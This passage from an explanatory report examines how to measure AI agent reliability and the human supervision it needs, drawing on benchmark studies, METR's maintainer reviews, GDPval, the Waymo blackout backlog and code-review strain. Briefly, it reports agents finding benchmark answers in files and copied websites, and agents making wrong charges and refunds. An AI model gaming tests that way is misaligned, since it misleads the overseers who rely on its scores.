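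| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (probability of a violation × its average severity) |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

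Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and the study used 165 of them. In τ-bench, a customer service agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The study used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24.

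Those errors make a large difference. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, a results page for an OpenAI model, gives an accuracy of 51.6% on the original airline tasks. Princeton reports 67.7% for the same model on the 26 checked tasks. A buyer who stress-tests an agent with a faulty answer key will blame the agent for the key's mistakes, so someone should check the key first.

### Repeating each task

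Language models usually generate text partly at random. Even with random sampling turned off, tiny rounding differences on busy servers can change what an agent does. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran every task five times.

Their formula for consistent results comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome. If an agent solves a task in a share *p* of runs, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives:

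1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

A task that the agent solves in 80% of runs has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so a customer who makes the same request every week for five weeks has about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one failure.

Two agents can both be 80% accurate on ten tasks but differ in consistency. The first always solves the same eight and never solves the other two, so its consistency is 1. The second solves each task in 80% of runs, so its consistency is 0.36. A firm can give the first agent the eight tasks it solves and keep the other two for staff, but it has to check the second agent's work on every task.

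An agent can also get a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time. A task that the agent solves in only 20% of runs also scores 0.36, and one that it never solves scores a perfect 1. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard of the study's results, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest consistency of results, at 0.80. A buyer should therefore also look at the share of tasks that an agent solved every time.

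Five runs are also too few for a precise estimate. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 80%. All five runs will succeed about a third of the time, making the task look perfectly consistent. Averaged over many such tests, the consistency score is 0.49, while the true success rate would give 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues meant the formula to describe the runs they observed, so this isn't an error, but a buyer who uses it to predict future behaviour will be too optimistic. An earlier version of the formula scored too low because it gave zero to every task with mixed results. The final paper corrected this, so the consistency figures in the widely shared February preprint are out of date.

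Repeated runs can't reveal an error that the agent makes every time. If it misreads the refund policy in the same way in all five runs, the results will be consistent, and only someone who knows the policy will notice the mistake. Each extra run also has to be checked, which takes little effort if software can compare a database with the right answer but a lot if a person has to read a report.

### Rewording requests and breaking tools

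To test sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each request five times in the way hurried people type, with abbreviations, typos and fragments such as "latest census pls". Scores averaged over the two benchmarks range from 0.76 to 0.96, which means that an agent that is normally 80% accurate would drop to about 61% at the lowest score and 77% at the highest.

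Most of the newer models handled rewording well on τ-bench, but several became much less accurate on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading does limited damage in customer service because the agent has only a few valid actions. An agent that misreads an open-ended question can run the wrong web search and build on the results. If they are right, a buyer can't assume that an agent that handles rewording on simple forms will also handle it on research tasks.

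In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) ran a similar test on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks, using GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% when Gupta introduced rewording, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Failures almost quadrupled, from 5 in 160 runs to 19. But the evidence is thin, because there were only 20 tasks, with two runs of each per condition, and both models are now old. Gupta also claims that ordinary single-run scores overestimate reliability by 20% to 40%, but the gaps in the paper's own tables are smaller.

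Automatic rewording can change the task. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The reworded task is to find the population of Paris, which saves the agent most of the work. Someone should compare each new version with the original before using it. Once a firm has real customer requests, they are better than reworded ones, because customers also leave out facts, ask for two things at once and change their minds.

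Fault injection means making the agent's tools fail on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues simulated timeouts, server errors, usage limits and damaged responses in 20% of tool calls. In a separate test, they renamed data fields and changed date and time formats, as a software update might. Most models scored close to 1 on both tests, though a few scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Agents generally handled these technical problems better than changes in wording, though most people would expect the reverse.

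The fault test was milder than the 20% figure suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail about one time in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), which leaves roughly 2% of calls with a lasting fault. A buyer can't infer from high scores under those conditions what the agent would do if a payment system went down for an hour.

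Gupta tested faults separately and found that usage limits did the most harm, because agents tended to give up instead of waiting and trying again. The difference was small, with 75 successes in 80 runs compared with 79 in 80 for timeouts. Usage limits still seem worth testing, since an agent that gives up when it reaches one may need only a better retry rule. The first faults to inject are those in the firm's own incident logs. Fault injection can't cover failures that nobody has recorded or imagined, and the most dangerous of those may look like success, as when a database returns last week's prices without an error message.

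### What the 15 models showed

Overall reliability on the tracker ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, and accuracy from 16.7% to 80%. Reliability improved slightly over 24 months, mostly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In the final round of testing, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than earlier models from the same companies, but no more reliable on GAIA.

Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, improved clearly in the newer models. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. An agent may therefore correctly report that it succeeds about 70% of the time without indicating which 30% it got wrong. A firm needs that information to hand doubtful cases to a person.

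Larger models were not always more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because a more capable model can attempt a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. In the safety tests on τ-bench, newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

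Consistency also depends on the type of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other. An overall score is a poor guide to a job that resembles neither benchmark, and two benchmarks are a narrow sample of office work.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might have produced different results. GPT-4o judged the safety violations, so its mistakes affect the safety scores. There were only 26 airline tasks, so each accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The team also found that agents working on GAIA could find the answers in a file they had access to or on websites that had copied the benchmark. The team blocked access to both for the final version, but a firm that builds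 its own tests should keep the answers where the agent can't access them.

The comparison between rising accuracy and flat reliability also needs care because the two scales differ. Nearly every agent gets at least 0.84 for robustness, which keeps the overall reliability score high even for poor agents and leaves it little room to rise. The score isn't a probability either. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say they can't yet apply that definition to agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or which tasks and conditions to assume. A score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that an agent fails 13% of the time, and a buyer can't use it to calculate the expected loss on a job.

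They also argue that tests like theirs could have given early warning of several public failures, including the deleted Replit database. That is plausible, but they did not run the tests on those products. The individual measures are more useful to a buyer than the total score, since low robustness to wording and low consistency need different fixes.

### Having practitioners judge the output

All of these tests depend on the scoring rule to separate good work from bad. The simplest way to check whether it does is to take outputs that passed and show them to the people who would have to use them, without saying where the outputs came from.

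In March 2026 METR published a study that did this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent solves a problem if its code change passes a set of automated tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the tests. They could accept each change or ask for revisions, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written it.

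Reviewers can be inconsistent too, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by this human baseline, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The models' benchmark scores were on average 35 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

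Some of the rejected changes were merely verbose or broke the project's style rules. Others damaged unrelated code or didn't fix the problem, even though they had passed. Fussiness over final details doesn't explain the gap, because METR got a similar result when it counted a change as successful if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions or a round of feedback might fix many of the problems. For a buyer, the gap is better understood as work that someone still has to do or direct after the tests pass. The study doesn't measure how long that work takes.

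The maintainers also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents, but they may have recognised some of the old human changes, which would have raised the baseline. With 47 human changes, the true baseline acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, a model with a 34% acceptance rate could score from 42% to 62% after adjustment.

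Acceptance also seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference mostly disappeared when METR looked only at the leading model of each period. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

A buyer can copy the design on a small scale by giving experienced staff a mix of the system's work and finished human work with the labels removed. Without the human work, METR would have blamed the agents for all the disagreement. Practitioners can spot problems that no automatic rule covers, but they are slow and expensive and may miss an error that takes months to cause trouble. A sample this small also won't find rare disasters.

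### Would a capable enough system need these tests?

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two 80% agents above do. Some people object that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent with perfect accuracy, which is consistent by definition and can state full confidence in everything it does, but they point out that agents on realistic tasks are far from perfect.

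Their own results partly support the objection. The six most accurate agents on the tracker also have the six highest overall reliability scores. The scoring formulas are part of the reason. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so better accuracy raises its reliability score even if it gets no better at recognizing its own limits.

Consistency also depends on accuracy. An agent with average accuracy *a* can't have a consistency of results below (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy, the score can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so it is well worth measuring, but at 99% it must be at least 0.96, so measuring it adds little information.

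The other measures don't follow from accuracy in this way. An agent could answer 99% of benchmark questions correctly and still fail a quarter of them when users reword them, because the benchmark contains only the original wording. Its errors on the other 1% could be harmless or disastrous. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80%, ties for the worst discrimination of all 15. Its AUC is 0.54, so its confidence barely separates its successes from its failures. GPT-5.5 is less accurate, at 71%, but has an AUC of 0.74.

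In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider a more practical version of the objection, that if an agent is right 99% of the time, perhaps a firm can live with the other 1% even if nobody can predict it. They answer that for high-stakes autonomous work, reliability stops being an issue only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They reject a straight-line extension of the current trend, which would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years, because, like Karpathy, they expect each further nine to be as hard to reach as the last.

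The doubt about reaching those levels is a judgement rather than a finding, because their benchmarks are far too small to measure 99.9%. The threshold also depends on the job. A firm that drafts product descriptions may well accept unpredictable errors in 1% of cases, but the refund company cannot, because its limit is one leak in 24,000. If an agent gets 99% of a firm's own cases right, running each case five times will reveal little more. The firm's effort is better spent on testing new sites, rewording and faults, and on assessing how severe the remaining errors are.

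## Measuring what supervision costs

After testing, a firm knows roughly how often a system fails and under what conditions. To decide whether the system is worth using, the firm also has to know how many hours people will spend supervising it. Firms commonly use four measures of supervision time, and each can understate the hours required.

| Measure | What it records | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
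| Review time per output | Minutes a person spends judging one output | It also falls when reviewers skim or stop reading |
| Rework | Hours spent correcting or redoing rejected outputs | It leaves out errors that surface after someone has accepted the output |
| Interventions per mile or hour | How often a person corrects, advises or takes over from the system | A two-second confirmation counts the same as a half-hour rescue |
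| Machines per operator | How many machines one person on duty supports at the same time | It rises if the firm cuts staff and lets the machines wait |

Review time and rework measure supervision when a person checks finished work, such as a report or a code change. For machines that run on their own but sometimes need help, the measures are interventions and machines per operator. Either way, the buyer pays for human hours, so a count of interventions is of little use without their length. A delivery robot that needs ten six-second confirmations an hour takes one minute of a person's time, while one that needs a single 20-minute rescue an hour takes twenty minutes despite its lower intervention rate. The rate can also fall without any change in the system, for example if a robotaxi company drives more of its miles on quiet roads.

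### When checking saves time

Suppose a person reviews every output, uses it if it is acceptable, and otherwise throws it away and does the job from scratch. The expected time per job is:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Here *M* is the machine's time, *R* is the time to review its output, *w* is the share of outputs that are acceptable, and *H* is the time a person takes to do the whole job. The firm pays for a review of every output and pays a person to do the whole job when the output is unacceptable.

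Take a report that a person writes in 7 hours and reviews in 1.5, and a system that drafts it in a few minutes. If half the drafts are acceptable, the expected time is 1.5 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 hours, a saving of two. Setting the expected time equal to *H* gives the point at which the system saves nothing:

*w* = (*M* + *R*) / *H*

For this report, the break-even acceptance rate is 1.5/7, or about 0.21. If fewer than about one draft in five is acceptable, the firm loses time by using the system.

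| Acceptable drafts | Review (hours) | Expected redoing (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 21% | 1.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.35 | 1.85 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

When 95% of drafts are acceptable, review takes up about four-fifths of the total time. Halving the error rate at that point would save about ten minutes per report, while halving the review time would save 45.

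The formula assumes that the reviewer accepts every good draft and rejects every bad one, which real reviewers do not. It also assumes that a rejected draft is worthless. A person can often repair it, and the repair time then replaces *H* in the last term. If repairs take 2 hours, the report above takes 2.5 hours on average instead of 5, and the system saves time even if no draft is acceptable without repair. But someone may spend an hour on a repair and then give up and start again, so a firm should time its repairs.

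Averaging across different jobs causes a less obvious error. Suppose one job takes a person 1 hour and another takes 13, and the system always succeeds at the short job and always fails at the long one. The average job takes 7 hours and half the drafts are acceptable, so the formula again gives 5 hours. But the person has to redo the 13-hour job every time, so the actual average is 1.5 + 6.5 = 8 hours, longer than without the system. Since systems tend to fail more on long jobs, a firm should apply the formula to each type of job separately.

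### OpenAI's estimates for office work

The best-known use of this formula is in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii must write an illustrated procedure for managing reservations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by the models and a human expert.

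On average, the experts took 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at median wages, and the graders took 109 minutes to assess an output, worth $86. The table compares the speed of experts using each model with that of unaided experts. A figure below 1 means the model slows the expert down.

| Model | Output better than the expert's | Ignoring review | One try, then the expert does it | Repeated tries |
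|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 finished a task in about four and a half minutes, 90 times as fast as the expert. The average task took about 360 minutes including review and redoing, compared with 404 minutes for the expert alone. Running the model cost about 76 cents per task, less than a hundredth of the cost of reviewing its work, so a cheaper model would barely change the total cost.

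The last column assumes that the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. This takes 1/*w* tries on average, so the expected time is (*M* + *R*)/*w*. The break-even point is the same as with one try, but the gains above it and the losses below it are larger. This assumes that a second draft is as likely to succeed as the first. Some agents fail the same task every time, in which case the expert would keep reviewing bad drafts indefinitely. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their figures, if anything, understate how much the models help, because a person improves the instructions after each failure and gets quicker at reviewing. They did not measure either effect.

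The choice of *w* matters more. The study counts an output as a success only if the grader preferred it to the expert's, but most firms would settle for less. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 outputs that had lost and most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29% of the losing outputs as bad or catastrophic, so at most about 18% of all GPT-5's outputs were unusable. Setting *w* to 0.82 raises the formula's speed-up from 1.12 to about 2.2. The estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis, which appeared in about 3% of the losing outputs.

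The other inputs are uncertain too. The experts reported their own times, though other professionals checked them. The graders ranked two or more pieces of work, which takes longer than reading one but may take less care than signing off on it. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the review that a human expert's work would normally get. Adding 109 minutes for that review to every human-made version raises GPT-5's speed-up from 1.12 to about 1.20. In the other direction, the formula omits the time someone at a real firm would spend writing instructions. Each task came with full written instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the team cut them to less than half their length.

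Models have improved. A later poster for *GDPval* reports that the best model matched or beat the experts on about 74% of tasks. If review still takes 109 minutes and a firm accepts ties, the speed-up is about 1.9. As long as a person reviews every output, even a model that never failed would give a speed-up of at most 3.7 (404 divided by 109).

### How many machines one person can support

With a fleet of machines, nobody reviews each action. An operator waits for requests, and the cost depends on how many machines can share that operator. Robotics researchers work this out from two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long an operator can ignore a machine before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator then has to spend on it. Each machine takes up *IT* minutes out of every *NT* + *IT*, so the most machines one person can support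 is:

(*NT* + *IT*) / *IT*

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits this formula to Olsen and Goodrich and reports that in earlier studies one person could command 8 to 12 robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes similar tests on a simulated search task, where the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Operators had to give the robots their goals. Self-driving cars need much less direction, so the limit for a fleet can be far higher.

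Suppose 40 vehicles each need one minute of help every two hours. Together they need 40 minutes of help every two hours, a third of one operator's time. If snow or a street festival causes each vehicle to need a minute of help every ten minutes instead, together they need 40 minutes of help every ten minutes, four times what one operator can give. The maximum number of vehicles per operator falls from 120 to ten, although the vehicles and the operator haven't changed.

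No firm can run close to the limit, because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly a minute, the average wait under queueing theory is roughly *ρ*/(2(1 − *ρ*)) minutes, where *ρ* is the share of the operator's time that requests fill. When requests fill a third of the operator's time, the average wait is 15 seconds. At 90%, it is four and a half minutes, and some vehicles wait much longer. A car that is blocking a junction can't wait that long, so the firm has to pay operators to sit idle much of the time. Large teams need less slack because a request can go to whoever is free, but only if vehicles get into difficulty at unrelated times.

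Published estimates of supervision time often give only an average. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person spent rescuing one robot as it learned four manual tasks. From those times, the paper calculates that rescuing ten robots would take between 8.5% and 30.8% of an operator's time, depending on the task. It notes that these averages set no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. The paper did not test ten robots together.

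Sharing an operator can also make robots less successful. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided robot arms reaching for objects in clutter. With a limit of five minutes per attempt, 20 attempts take up to 100 minutes of the operator's time with one robot, but up to 25 minutes with four working at once. The four robots took slightly longer to plan their movements and succeeded less often than robots that didn't share an operator.

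### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its robotaxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog.

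According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to move it in the rest. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed help.

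San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 manual retrievals of robotaxis. Its summary of a March 2026 city hearing also gives a figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which apparently counts stops rather than cars. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

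The assumption that cars need help at unrelated times failed during the power cut. If ten of the 40 vehicles in the earlier example reach dark signals at the same moment and each needs a minute of the operator's time, the last one waits nine minutes, even if the operator was idle beforehand. A waiting car can also block others, causing more delays. In a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car's request separately.

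Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Confirmation requests from a few dozen cars add very little work for staff, but requests from hundreds of cars in one blackout created the bottleneck. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals triggers an alert. A buyer should therefore base its staffing on the worst hour it expects, estimating how many machines one event could stop at once and how long each can safely wait.

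### Staffing ratios and missing intervention rates

Companies publish some staffing figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. According to the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen (2026), this widely repeated ratio was calculated by a newsletter, not by Waymo. The Chinese company WeRide reports 40 vehicles per operator in China, up from 10 in 2024. It attributes the increase to better software for remote staff and to cars that handle more unusual situations themselves. Elektroniktidningen gives 20 vehicles per operator for Pony AI, another Chinese company, and only 3 for WeRide in Saudi Arabia.

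These ratios don't measure how often the cars need help. Forty vehicles fill a third of an operator's time whether each needs one minute every two hours or ten seconds every 20 minutes, but in the second case they make six times as many requests. A company can also raise its ratio by keeping its operators busier and letting cars wait longer, or lower it as a precaution in a new city, which may partly explain WeRide's figure in Saudi Arabia. Waymo's 3,000 vehicles include any that are parked or charging, and its 70 agents include a team that deals with collisions and the police.

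Dividing the work done by the hours on duty is more informative. Seventy agents around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. Waymo says its cars give over 400,000 rides and drive over four million miles a week, so it pays for at most about 1.8 minutes of remote assistance per ride, or an hour per 340 miles. That is far less labour than a taxi driver's, and much of it may be idle time. But the figure excludes customer support and the crews who retrieve stuck cars, and it describes ordinary weeks. If the 829 cars in the power cut had all needed one minute of help at the same moment, 70 agents with nothing else to do would have taken about 12 minutes to answer them.

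In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their cars call on remote staff, and in what share of cases the human's input changes what the car does. All seven withheld the first figure, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office.

Senator Markey's office published the companies' letters in one file, beginning with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Most of the companies cite trade secrets, and some add that the numbers would mislead. Waymo calls the raw number of requests immaterial because the car settles the vast majority by itself before an agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked for the share that changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that too. A buyer needs to count the requests that hold a car in place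 until someone answers, as some did during the power cut.

May Mobility argues in its letter that companies' figures aren't comparable because no standard exists. That is a good reason to create one. California's definition of a stoppage, two minutes or more in which a vehicle can't proceed unaided, is a start.

According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of the company's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that Motional's cars got better at passing obstacles. It doesn't show how much work remains for people, because the share could be the same whether total interactions had fallen by nine-tenths or doubled.

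Markey's office concludes that the secrecy casts doubt on how autonomous the cars are. The secrecy is weak evidence, since a company with a good rate might also want to hide it from competitors. A buyer has more leverage than a senator because it can ask for the data under a confidentiality agreement and refuse to buy without it. It should ask for requests per operating hour, the share of requests in which the machine has to wait, the average handling time, and the longest waits in the worst week. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if the load gets too high, a safeguard worth writing into a contract.

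### Code review as a bottleneck

When programmers use AI, each change takes time to review, and all changes compete for the same few reviewers. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

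The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Only part of this increase was due to AI, because early adopters were already more productive and output rose across the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers as a control, and estimated that adoption multiplied output by about 1.46. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

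The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Combined with the growth in volume, the percentages imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A manager who tracked only human review time per change would probably have seen it fall and recorded a saving, even though the company was supervising less.

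It is unclear whether that did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common than new features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Perhaps much of the old reviewing caught few problems, or the automated reviewers caught enough. He and colleagues read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so they treat its gains as an upper bound.

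Other sources report a similar strain on reviewers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. Software tools usually record review time from start to finish, including hours when nobody was looking at the change, so the 91% may reflect waiting more than reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers blame the heavier burden on larger and more numerous changes, pressure to produce, and authors who neglect their own submissions. They say this burden leads to shallow or skipped reviews. StrongDM, one company the paper describes, instructs its agents that humans must not review code.

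MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Slow review would produce this gap, but so would developers spending the extra effort on features that few users want.

The time that individual developers save is also hard to measure. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a 2026 update, METR said that newer tools probably do speed developers up. It could not say by how much, because many developers withheld tasks from the study that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

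According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), its research agents needed human intervention in over half of the 4- to 8-hour tasks they completed. The agents completed 35% of tasks of that length, so if both figures describe the same work, they finished fewer than 18% without help. The intervention figure doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from an afternoon's work.

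A buyer can avoid most of these problems by running a timed trial on its own work. It should choose at random which jobs the system handles and which are done the old way, including jobs that staff would rather use AI for. It should record the time of everyone involved, including whoever writes the instructions, reviews the output and repairs it, and then compare the hours per finished job for the two methods. It should keep recording for some weeks after delivery, so that the system's total includes time spent fixing errors the reviewers missed.

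## Checking that the supervisor catches the errors

A timed trial shows how many hours people spend supervising a system, but not how many of its errors they notice. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of a system's errors that its supervisor notices and corrects. If the system makes errors at a rate *e*, the rate that remains after supervision is:

residual error = *e*(1 − *c*)

A system with a 5% error rate makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 90% of them corrects 45, leaving a residual error rate of 0.5%. If a new version has a 1% error rate, but the reviewer becomes less attentive and catches only 50% of errors, the system makes 10 errors, the reviewer corrects 5, and the residual error rate is still 0.5%.

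Reviewers also introduce errors by changing correct outputs. If they do this to a share *f* of the correct outputs, the residual error becomes *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

| System's error rate | Catch rate | Correct outputs spoiled | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 1.5% |

In the last row, the firm would get fewer errors without a reviewer. When a system is right 99% of the time and its reviewer catches half the errors, the reviewer cancels that benefit by introducing an error into one correct output in 200.

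A single catch rate can also mislead when some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose a reviewer corrects every misspelt letter and wrong payment from the refund agent but misses every leak of bank details. The reviewer catches almost 99% of errors, but the expected loss per 1,000 refunds falls only from $2,410 to $2,000. A firm should measure the catch rate separately for each serious type of error.

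### Why people stop noticing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask people to watch the automation. The watchers get less practice at the job, but have to take over in the unusual situations that the designers couldn't automate. Bainbridge also cited experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened.

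Rare errors are hard to find even for someone who is paying attention, because people who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself, makes this worse. It leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag and to act on wrong flags. Works in Progress cites a 2011 review in which clinicians who received incorrect guidance were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than colleagues who received none.

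Automation bias can occur even when people trust an AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident, but also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Such a reviewer catches fewer errors and changes more correct outputs to wrong ones.

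Some reviewers lack the information or time to catch more errors. Someone who sees only an AI's summary of a contract can judge whether the summary reads well, but not whether it left out a clause. The code reviewers whose workload doubled may have had too much to check.

### Paying people to stay attentive

Checking takes effort that an employer usually can't see. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that employers must pay more to get this effort as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

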